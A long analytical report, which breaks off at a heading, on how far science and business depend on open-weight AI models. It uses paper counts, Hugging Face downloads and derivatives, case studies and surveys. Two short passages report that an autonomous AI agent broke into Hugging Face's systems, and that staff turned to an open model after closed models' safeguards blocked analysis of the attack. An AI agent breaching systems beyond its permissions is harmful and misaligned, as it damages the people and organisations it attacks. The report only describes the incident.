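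Searches that do not rely on citations also find that many papers adapt models. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, searched the journals of four open-access publishers for phrases such as "deep learning", "model weights" and "Hugging Face". They found 1,833 natural-science papers that reused an existing model, about 70% of which had modified it for a different task. That rate is well above the 40%, partly because of the search terms. A paper that describes downloading and retraining a model is likely to contain "model weights", while a paper that describes sending questions to ChatGPT may contain none of the phrases.

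AI research leans towards open models too. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Meta's Llama was the model they used most often. About 36% of the papers concerned fine-tuning and other adaptation, and 49% concerned running finished models. Some of the work on running models, such as making them faster, needs the weights, but much of it may need only the model's outputs.

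### Language models since 2023

Dunivin separates papers that used one family of language models from papers that used several. A paper with several families is usually comparing them, so it may include an open model only to broaden the comparison. A paper with one family is more likely to use the model as a tool, and its authors had to choose which family to use. About 40% of the 157,446 papers used a single family. The table gives the shares for January to June 2026.

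| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (open) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (open) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (closed) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (closed) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek (open) | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Mistral (open) | 0.8% | 12.1% |

The 87.2% is impressive but is weak evidence of dependence on any particular model. Most of the comparisons that include Qwen would lose one entry if it were unavailable. Without any open models, researchers could still compare GPT, Gemini and Claude, but they could no longer say whether their findings held beyond a few companies' products.

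Among the single-family papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen gained much of what GPT lost. Qwen now accounts for half of the open-weight choices in this group. Western open models did not gain share. Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and Mistral remained marginal. The timing is consistent with the wider market, where Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026).

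Dunivin then compared open-model use by country in 48,129 papers that used a single model family and had a known country for the first or last author. Adjusted for publication date and research field, the odds of using an open-weight model were 2.23 times as high for papers from Chinese institutions as for papers with no visible link to China. Odds are the chance that a paper used an open model divided by the chance that it did not, so if 30% of the comparison papers used one, about 49% of the Chinese papers would have.

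Almost all of the difference came from Chinese models. By 2026, the adjusted share of papers choosing a Chinese open model was 37.1% at Chinese institutions and 9.2% among papers with no link to China. For other open models, the share was lower at Chinese institutions (15.0%) than among papers with no link to China (18.5%). Dunivin concludes that openness does not explain the pattern, since researchers who valued it should also have chosen Llama or Mistral more often.

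That inference is weaker than it looks, because researchers in Beijing who work in Chinese have good reason to pick Qwen over Llama even if they insist on open weights. Llama's share is therefore likely to be low whether or not they care about openness. The figures do show that the growth in open-weight use is uneven. Papers from Chinese institutions made up about a quarter of this sample's papers in 2026 but contributed 10.2 of the 23.1 percentage points by which open-weight use rose between 2023 and 2026.

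Even that contribution is uncertain, because the databases often lack authors' affiliations. Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. This is why the open-weight share in 2026 was only 35.8% in the regression sample, compared with 44.0% among all single-family papers. Many of the missing papers probably come from China, so the Chinese contribution may be larger than estimated.

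### Why one study finds 78% and the other 44%

Trišović and colleagues' 78% is a share of adoptions, while Dunivin's 44.0% is a share of papers that used a single family, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Counting each family once for every paper that used it gives a closer comparison. On that basis, Dunivin's figures for 2026 imply that about 57% of language model uses were of open-weight families.

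Much of the remaining gap comes from the kinds of model counted. Vision models dominate the MIT data, and the popular ones are open. Dunivin counted only language models, where closed products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are strong competitors. The search methods also differ. The MIT method relies on citations, so it probably undercounts closed models, since some were released without a paper to cite. OpenAI, for example, introduced ChatGPT with a blog post. Dunivin's search for model names avoids this problem.

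The trends are easier to reconcile. Use of closed models grew faster between 2020 and 2023 because capable ones had only just gone on sale. Open language models then improved and regained some share from 2023 to 2026. Neither the 78% nor the 57% is a share of all publications. According to Trišović and colleagues' corrected totals, about 1.4% of publications in 2024 used a foundation model, open or closed, although that share has probably grown since.

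### A rough estimate of dependence

Further training is the clearest sign in these data that a researcher needed the weights. If 78% of adoptions are of open models and researchers customised the model in 40% of those, then about 31% of adoptions (0.78 × 0.40) involved customising an open-weight model. This is a rough estimate that Trišović and colleagues do not calculate.

The true share of customised open models is probably lower than 31%. The same figures imply that researchers customised a model in about 35% of all adoptions, including the remaining models, which they customised at a rate of 18%. The corrected totals for 2024 imply a rate of 21% (0.3 out of 1.4). Reducing the 31% in the same proportion gives about 19%. That may be too low, because Trišović and colleagues deliberately made their correction severe and 2024 may not be typical. A range from a fifth to a third is reasonable.

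Even a perfect count of customised open models would not give an upper bound on how much research depends on weights. The classifier looked for further training, so it had no separate category for other work that needs the weights, such as merging or compressing models. It would also have counted a team that ran an unmodified model on its own computers as an ordinary user. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) describes such a case. To keep the articles it was analysing private, the team considered only models that could run locally, and shortlisted one version of Llama and three Mistral models. If its privacy rule was firm, the team depended on open weights as much as one that retrained a model.

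The count is not a lower bound either, because some researchers who customised an open model could have used a closed-model company's fine-tuning service instead. A team that fine-tuned BERT, an early open language model, in 2021 to sort newspaper articles might now get equally good results by giving a newer closed model written instructions. Almost every team could also have customised a different open model, so the 31% is very weak evidence of what any single release was worth.

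### Why the choice of an open model does not prove necessity

Price is one reason to choose an open model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, uses two Llama models because they are fast and affordable. It runs them through hosted services, so readers don't need to download the weights. A paper that follows the guide would count as open-weight adoption in either study, though a cheap closed model might have worked nearly as well. The benefit to the researchers would be the difference in price and quality between the two models, plus the value of being able to rerun the same model later.

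Habit and advice also affect which models researchers choose. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Seven wanted public rankings of models to show costs. Eight people recruited around one Canadian university cannot represent scientists in general, but their answers fit Michaelov and colleagues' observation that researchers often don't examine their choice of model.

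Language and availability could explain much of the Chinese pattern. A model may handle Chinese text better, or colleagues may already have it running on the department's computers. If a researcher cannot buy access to GPT or Claude, the best alternative to Qwen may be a closed Chinese service, and the benefit of Qwen's weights is then its advantage over that service. Neither Dunivin's data nor any other count based on published papers can separate these motives, because researchers who report using Qwen rarely name their second choice.

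Changes over time offer a small clue about second choices. Trišović's study of 62 language models found that scientific use of a model typically rises, peaks and falls. Use peaked about four years after release for models from 2019, but after about a year and a half for models from 2023. After accounting for release year, openness made little difference to how long a model stayed in use. Models available through an API had slightly more adoptions, though the evidence for this is weak. Researchers move on from individual models quickly, and some seem to switch between open families, since Llama's use has declined as Qwen's has risen. A scientist who has replaced one open model with another probably did not depend on the first.

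## What do downloads and fine-tuned copies measure?

Published papers leave out most users of open-weight models, including hobbyists and the many companies that never write up their work. Hugging Face's figures cover far more of them. Researchers and journalists often measure demand by a model's downloads from the site and by the number of derivative models people make from it through fine-tuning, merging or compression. Both figures are good for following broad trends, but neither reliably measures use.

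### How Hugging Face counts a download

The weights of a large model on Hugging Face can fill dozens of files. To avoid counting one download dozens of times, the site counts only requests for a single small file, usually the one that holds the model's settings. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, this includes requests for details about the file that don't download it. A program that checks every morning whether its copy is up to date can therefore raise the count by one each day, even if it downloads nothing.

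Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers. It counts every GGUF file, so someone who downloads a folder of ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads, though most people take only one. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the figures also include repeat downloads by the same user.

Automated requests probably make up most of the largest download totals. In the first seven months of 2026, Hugging Face counted 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text by meaning. That is more than seven million a day, yet the model has only 5,156 likes from the site's users. These figures come from The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the site's August report.

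Some automated downloads reflect almost no use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its testing system automatically downloads OPT-125M, a tiny Meta model that few people use for anything else. If Meta removed the model, vLLM's developers could test with another small one and lose almost nothing.

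Download counts also miss some use. Lambert and Brand point out that an organisation may download a model once and then run it on its own computers for years. Cloud companies keep their own copies, and some users get models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

A security incident at Hugging Face shows how valuable such unrecorded use can be. After an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. Staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure. The closed models were of very little use for that job, yet the episode would have added at most a handful of downloads to the open model's count.

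These problems matter less when the gap between two models is very large. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads of its models in six months, while Hugging Face put Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million for 2026. *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives Hugging Face's own figure for Qwen as 2.045 billion. Alibaba may have counted downloads from other sites. Qwen leads on either figure, but the two differ by almost a billion, so the exact size of its lead is doubtful. Hugging Face's guide for researchers advises against relying on downloads for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. One user of the site's forum also found that all-time counts for several models had fallen from one day to the next.

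### Five years of downloads

Longpre and colleagues made the most careful attempt to clean up these figures. They obtained Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which let them count at most one download per user, per model, per day. They then dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models and 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total. The 1.55 billion raw downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in seven months equal about 70% of the 2.2 billion deduplicated downloads that those 851,000 models received in five years.

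For its main results, *Economies of Open Intelligence* also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models. This removes much of the automated traffic, but it also removes real use. The MIT study of papers found that scientists in medicine, physics and engineering typically use models more than five years old, so this rule excludes nearly all of their downloads. A revised version of the paper reports results with no age limit and with a six-month limit. In both, concentration still fell and then rose again in 2025, though old models dominated downloads when there was no limit.

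Longpre and colleagues measured concentration partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and 0.1 if ten developers have a tenth each. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and the top hundred developers had more than 90%. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, led thousands of people to publish their own adaptations. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20% of downloads to more than half. In 2025 concentration began to rise again, mainly because of DeepSeek and Qwen.

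The kinds of developer changed too. The table shows shares of downloads among the 2,875 most popular models.

| Kind of developer | 2022 and earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated individuals | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profit organisations | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Users may depend on companies as much as before even though the companies' share has declined, because many of the individuals and communities repackage models that companies trained. The lmstudio-community account, which converts other developers' models into formats that are easier to run, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%) among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. If ten accounts upload compressed copies of Qwen, the market looks less concentrated, but all ten accounts depend on Alibaba's release.

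This also helps explain why estimates of China's share differ so much. Longpre and colleagues put it at 17.1% for models created in that year, just ahead of 15.8% for the United States. Hugging Face's spring report (2026) gives 41% for the past year, and Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) give more than 45% for 2025. Longpre and colleagues appear to credit each download to whoever uploaded the copy, so a community's conversion of Qwen does not count as Chinese. More than half of the downloads in their ranking belong to individuals or online groups with no assigned country. Praas and colleagues also used the Longpre study's public dashboard, whose data include more duplicates.

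Most downloads are of small models, whatever the counting rule. In 2025 the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, but the median had 406 million. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1%. The American debate over Kimi K3 and its rivals is about the models in that 1%. Total downloads therefore mostly count small models, which are the easiest to replace.

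Lambert and Brand correct for size by comparing each model's downloads with a target for its size class. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its target. American models have thus done well among large models, even though Qwen dominates total downloads. This is modest evidence that some users of large Chinese models would have an acceptable American substitute.

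### How Hugging Face records a model's parents

Derivatives look like better evidence of dependence than downloads, because fine-tuning and compression both need the weights. Hugging Face relies mainly on uploaders to identify derivatives. According to its *Model Cards*, uploaders can name the base model in a field on their model's page. The site then works out whether the new model is a fine-tuned version, an adapter, a merged model or a compressed copy, unless the uploader specifies this.

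Many uploaders leave this information out. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no description or one that did not help identify their parents. Many of the rest named only the original ancestor. The researchers checked 500 descriptions by hand and estimated that fewer than half of the helpful ones named the immediate parent, which would be about a fifth of all the models.

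The records are good enough to trace how some model families developed. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives across five generations. Its eighteen direct descendants were thirteen compressed copies and five fine-tuned models, only two of which had descendants of their own. The model with the most direct descendants on the site was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, so a large number of derivatives doesn't necessarily reflect work on language models.

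### How many models descend from Qwen?

Qwen now has more recorded derivatives than any other family of language models, but the total depends on what is counted. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448, according to an extract published by Constellation Research, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's figure had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

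| Date in 2026 | Derivatives of Qwen | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March | More than 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| March, counting every model that tags Qwen | More than 200,000 | Hugging Face |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research |
| August | More than 300,000 | Alibaba, in Fortune |
| November | More than 170,000 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 |

The August count shows 82,506 derivatives for Google and implies about 58,000 for Meta, of which roughly 32,000 come from Llama. Qwen gained 180 to 210 derivatives a day, which is consistent with its rise to 170,000 by November. Lambert and Brand exclude format conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads, and they still find that Qwen supplied 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, against 11% for Meta. Qwen therefore does lead among people who adapt language models, though its exact number of derivatives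 is uncertain.

Most derivatives probably have few users. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of all models receive 99.2% of downloads. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, only about 22,000 of the 151,448 have reached 200 downloads. The 85.6% figure implies that about 426,000 models on Hugging Face had reached 200 downloads by August 2026, but Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier, so the two counts must use different rules.

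Many derivatives also duplicate each other. The community had made 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models by August, and Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. A conversion can be valuable because it may let someone run a model on an ordinary laptop. But the tenth conversion of the same model adds little, and converting a model takes far less work than fine-tuning it.

A few derivatives matter a lot. The AI Wire reports that most American open-weight models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese ones. This makes it harder to treat American models as substitutes for Chinese models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, American developers could keep using the versions they already had, but some of their next models would start from a weaker base.

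### Dividing the credit

Even a complete list of derivatives would not show how much of each one's value comes from the base model. Suppose a translation agency has an open-weight base model and an archive of its past translations. The model alone is worth 40 to the agency. The archive alone is worth 0 for this purpose, because there is no model to train on it. A version of the model fine-tuned on the archive is worth 100.

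One way to assign credit is to remove each part in turn and credit it with the value lost. Without the base model the agency loses 100, and without the archive it loses 60. Those credits add up to 160, more than the total value, because the value that depends on both parts is counted twice.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by giving each part credit for what it contributes to the parts already there, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

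| Order of arrival | Credit to the base model | Credit to the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, then archive | 40 | 60 |
| Archive, then base model | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

These credits add up to 100, which makes the Shapley value a reasonable way to share a reward among contributors. It is fairer than the two simple rules for counting downloads, which each give all 100 to one contributor. One rule credits a derivative's downloads to whoever uploaded it, here the agency. The other, which Longpre and colleagues sometimes use, follows the chain of parents back to the original model and credits its developer.

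The benefit of open weights depends on what the agency would have used without this model. The 100 and the 70 credited to the base model don't measure that benefit, because both assume the agency would have had no model at all. If it could have fine-tuned a closed model through an API and got a result worth 85, the benefit would be 100 − 85 = 15. If no suitable fine-tuning service existed, and the best it could get from giving a closed model written instructions was a result worth 70, the benefit would be 100 − 70 = 30. The base model's Shapley value would be 70 in both cases.

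Another open-weight model makes the difference larger. Suppose a rival base model is also worth 40 alone and would be worth 98 after fine-tuning on the archive. Releasing the first model then adds only 2. If the Shapley calculation includes the rival, averaging over the six possible orders gives about 31 to the first model, 30 to the rival and 40 to the archive. The first model's credit is much larger than the 2 its release added, and the rival gets almost as much credit although the agency never uses it.

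### How much does fine-tuning gain, and for how long?

In the agency's case, the 15 is the margin by which a fine-tuned open model beats a fine-tuned closed one. Download and derivative counts don't measure quality, so evidence on that margin has to come from tests of particular models. Hugging Face's spring report claims that fine-tuning often quickly narrows the gap between small models and the most capable ones, but it gives no measurements.

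The Ohio State team's fine-tuned chemistry model from the CSET review beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many tasks. This is strong evidence that specialised data can matter more than general ability, but weaker evidence for open weights, because the team compared its model with closed models that had not been fine-tuned on chemistry examples. The gain would be smaller against a closed model fine-tuned on the same data.

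A fine-tuned model can also beat a closed model because its base model was already better. In one test of web page design, the general-purpose GLM-5.2 ranked above Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model, a researcher has to test the base model, the fine-tuned model and a closed model fine-tuned on the same data. The test also has to cover work outside the target task, where light fine-tuning hurt performance at Thomson Reuters.

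The chemistry result is also out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released several newer generations of models since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Beating those two no longer means beating the best closed alternative. Suppose an open model is four months behind the best closed one, and fine-tuning improves it on one task as much as nine months of general progress would. The fine-tuned model then starts five months ahead on that task, and closed models catch up five months later if they keep improving at the same pace. The lead could last much longer on tasks that depend on private documents or unusual data, because general progress helps less there.

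The team's dataset stays useful longer than any one model the team trains on it. When a model loses its lead, the team can fine-tune a newer open-weight model on the same data, if somebody has released one. The team's continuing benefit from open weights therefore depends on a steady supply of new releases, and the number of derivatives of an old model is very weak evidence of that benefit.

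## Why do companies choose open weights, and what would they use instead?

Companies that build on open-weight models usually give some mix of six reasons: price, data confidentiality, offline use, control over versions, the ability to adapt the model, and fear of depending on one supplier. Closed developers already sell products that partly meet each of these needs, so the counterfactual benefit of open weights is the part that those products leave unmet.

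### Six reasons and their closed alternatives

One reason companies choose open weights is price. Many executives say they were paying for more capability than they needed. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin of the app-building company Anything, who compares using a leading model for routine work to "chartering a jet to cross the street". That supports using a smaller model, open or closed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell smaller closed models at lower prices, and switching to one may give companies much of the same saving.

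The remaining benefit is the price difference between a small closed model and an equally good open one, minus the cost of switching. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes the work of switching at the security company Tanium, which has to choose a model, decide how to host it and test it thoroughly. If that work cost $200,000 and the open model saved 50 cents per thousand requests, a company would break even after 400 million requests. So price is a strong reason to switch for a company with heavy traffic and a weak one for a company still trying out ideas.

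**Confidential data.** A bank that doesn't want a supplier to keep its data can sign a zero-retention contract, under which the supplier does not store prompts and answers after processing them. Such contracts can change. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Willing's (2026) *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed this policy in September after discussions with more than 100 business customers. It is introducing a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud space the customer controls. In the meantime, eligible customers can use its Fable models without retention, though Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company can withdraw this arrangement.

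This episode is a weaker argument for open weights than it seems. The rule covered only the Fable and Mythos models, and customers could keep using other Claude models under their existing agreements. A company willing to accept the quality of an open-weight model could probably have accepted one of those instead. A more lasting difference between open and closed models is where the data goes. As Willing points out, a provider can delete prompts while other operational data remains subject to its infrastructure and jurisdiction. A company avoids this completely only by running the model on its own computers. If it uses an inference provider, as Airbnb does, it still relies on a contract, although it can choose among providers.

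Some organisations choose open weights because their computers have no outside connection, and closed developers long offered them little. Google made its Gemini models generally available on such isolated systems in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), so a defence ministry has at least one closed alternative. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then support their latest models on customers' own premises, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

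Models hosted in a data centre don't work on a phone without a signal. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone. He says they could not have rented this. That is true of an API, but a developer could sell an app with a closed model inside it, or train a small image classifier from scratch.

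Some companies choose open weights so that they can keep using the same version of a model. Closed developers sell dated versions of their models but eventually retire them. Running a closed model on one's own premises doesn't solve this. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers who operate the system themselves to download new releases, and exclude unsupported versions from Google's protection against intellectual property claims. Keeping a fixed version is worth most to a company that has to retest its product after every change, and the benefit is roughly the cost of the retests avoided. A company that wants a better model every few months gains little from keeping an old one.

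**Adaptation.** OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, so the closest alternatives among closed models are Google's tuning of Gemini and Amazon's Nova Forge. Either may be enough for a company that wants a model to learn its documents or house style. But both tie the company to one developer's base models, and neither lets it take the finished model elsewhere.

**Dependence on one supplier.** Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that using open-weight models avoids the risk of an AI lab creating a competing product. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of Smartsheet, sees them as a hedge against volatile token prices. Accounts with several closed developers provide much of the same protection, and would have helped companies that lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. But they don't help if all the closed developers raise prices or enter the customer's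 market. Smartsheet mostly uses Anthropic and Amazon models and is only exploring open ones, so it may benefit from having the option before it uses an open model, and counting users would not capture that benefit.

### Would a closed model have served Cursor and Airbnb?

Cursor, the maker of an AI-assisted code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. After users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor continued the pretraining on data that emphasised code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the Cursor product.

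Programmers could have used a closed model instead of Cursor's Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that on Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 63.9. Cursor itself had a stronger reason to want open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI supply it with models but also compete with it through low-cost subscriptions, which leaves it little room to set its own prices. Buying more access from them would not have solved that problem.

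Without open weights, Cursor could have tried to train a base model itself. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base. If Cursor supplied the other three quarters, making a similar base would have taken about a third more computing than it used. The Decoder reports the quarter as a share of pretraining alone, which would make the increase smaller relative to the total. Cursor would also have needed data, specialist staff and time to recover from failed attempts. It would probably have faced a delay and a large expense, and might have given up.

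If only Kimi K2.5 had been unavailable, the loss would have been much smaller, because GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost as well on Epoch's index. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, so it didn't need a new open release.

Airbnb uses Qwen mainly for its price and speed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's customer-service agent uses 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google. Chief executive Brian Chesky said Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap", and used OpenAI's latest models less in live service. Airbnb said the agent had reduced the number of users who needed a human representative by 15%. By early 2026 it was resolving more than 40% of issues without one, according to CXM's *Airbnb Claims "Best AI Self-Solve in All of Travel"*.

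Those results come from the whole system, and a smaller closed model could probably have done Qwen's part of the work. If so, the benefit of open weights to Airbnb is the money and response time it saves by not using that model. Neither figure is public.

A third example is easy to misread. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running AI models by 73% after moving to open models on vLLM, and needed only a third as many GPUs. Because a company that buys a closed model through an API doesn't need its own GPUs, Stripe was already running at least some models itself, and much of the saving may have come from more efficient software.

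### Why didn't Hugging Face use a closed model?

Hugging Face's analysis of its July 2026 breach is a rarer case, because the company turned to GLM-5.2 only after closed models' safeguards had blocked the work. Staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent, identify the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this required submitting large volumes of real attack commands, which the safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

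With GLM-5.2, staff finished in hours what would usually take days. The attack data, and the credentials it mentioned, never left the company.

The obstacle was permission, since nothing suggests that the closed models lacked the ability. Anthropic already let defenders apply to have some blocks lifted on its Opus and Sonnet models. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, it aimed to decide on applications within two business days, required customers to let it retain their data, and warned that approved users might still encounter blocks. OpenAI had a similar programme and added Hugging Face to it after the breach (OpenAI, 2026).

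Without open weights, Hugging Face could have waited for approval or analysed the log more slowly by other means. Open weights therefore probably saved it some days, at a time when it needed to know which credentials to revoke. The choice of GLM-5.2 mattered less, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was also available and had done well on AISI's cybersecurity tasks.

Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. A company that prepares this far ahead could also apply for vetted access to a closed model. This route has improved since October, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. However, a vetted company still normally has to let Anthropic keep the data, and Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

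Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this story, because its business depends on open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let staff work "without asking anyone's permission". Still, the company described a specific failure that Anthropic could have disputed, and wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

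### The Mozilla and SlashData survey

Individual cases cannot show how common these situations are. The largest recent survey on the subject comes from Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, which questioned 1,494 developers in May 2026. All of them were adding AI features to applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* gives the main results:

| | Open models | Closed models |
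|---|---|---|
| Developers who use them | 79% | 71% |
| Their users who have reached the pilot stage | 60% | 65% |
| Their users who run them in production | 51% | 63% |
| Production rate, companies with 2 to 50 employees | 53% | 54% |
| Production rate, companies with more than 1,000 employees | 57% | 73% |

The rows on company size come from a survey of 954 professional developers. Half of all respondents use both open and closed models, 29% use only open ones and 21% use only closed ones. About 63% of those who use open models (50 out of 79) therefore already use a closed one, though perhaps for different work. More respondents use open models than closed ones overall (79% against 71%), but closed models lead in production. Multiplying the rates gives about 40% of all respondents running an open model in production and 45% running a closed one.

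Mozilla also asked about difficulties with open models, and of 1,411 respondents, 27% named high infrastructure costs, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 17% inadequate performance. It then compared people who had stopped using open models with people who still used them, in a sample of 1,410. Cost and compliance troubled both groups about equally, so they probably don't explain why people stop. People who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems, and Carey lists integration, maintenance and operational complexity as the most common.

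These problems are worst for companies that run models themselves. An inference provider can take over most of the work, but the customer then gives up offline use and some control over its data. So the companies that most need the weights also tend to have the most work running the models.

SlashData argues that better tools would help more than better models, because large companies, despite their money and expertise, do hardly better than small ones at getting open models into production. Another possible explanation is that large companies have less reason to finish open-weight projects because they have better closed alternatives, with negotiated contracts and dedicated support.

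Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, and its announcement of the report urges readers to be "owners, not renters" and calls for investment in tools for open models. The low production rate is more credible because it runs against Mozilla's interest. The explanation that tools are to blame supports Mozilla's campaign, so it deserves more caution.

### Why stated reasons don't reveal the alternative

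According to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026), 30% of developers who chose open models gave lower cost as the main reason and 28% gave privacy. These answers don't show what the developers would have used otherwise.

Two developers might both answer "lower cost" when surveyed about why they chose open weights. Without them, one would have paid 5% more for a small closed model, while the other would have dropped the feature because no closed model was affordable. Open weights are worth far more to the second developer, but the survey records the same answer for both. "Privacy" is ambiguous in the same way, since one respondent may have been able to sign a zero-retention contract while another was legally barred from sending the data out.

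The startup accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey of Y Combinator startup founders in a July letter opposing limits on foreign models. Nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models in their products, according to a commentary for the Atlantic Council. That shows wide use among startups, but the figure counts founders who could switch cheaply the same as those who could not. A more useful survey would ask developers what they would use instead for a particular task, what it would cost and how much worse it would be. Even those answers would be guesses, and some respondents would have reasons to exaggerate.

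Spending data suggest more modest use of open-weight models than surveys do. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, told Kulp that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. But spending data have the opposite bias from surveys and can understate use. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines may pay no AI supplier, and one that switches to a cheaper open model can use more AI while spending less.

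## How much money do users of open-weight models save?

Developers often choose open models to cut costs, but surveys rarely measure how much they save. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that users of closed models could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were better and cheaper. It also estimates that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more that year if those models had not existed. Only the second estimate is a counterfactual benefit of open weights, although the first is far better known.

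### Prices and usage on OpenRouter

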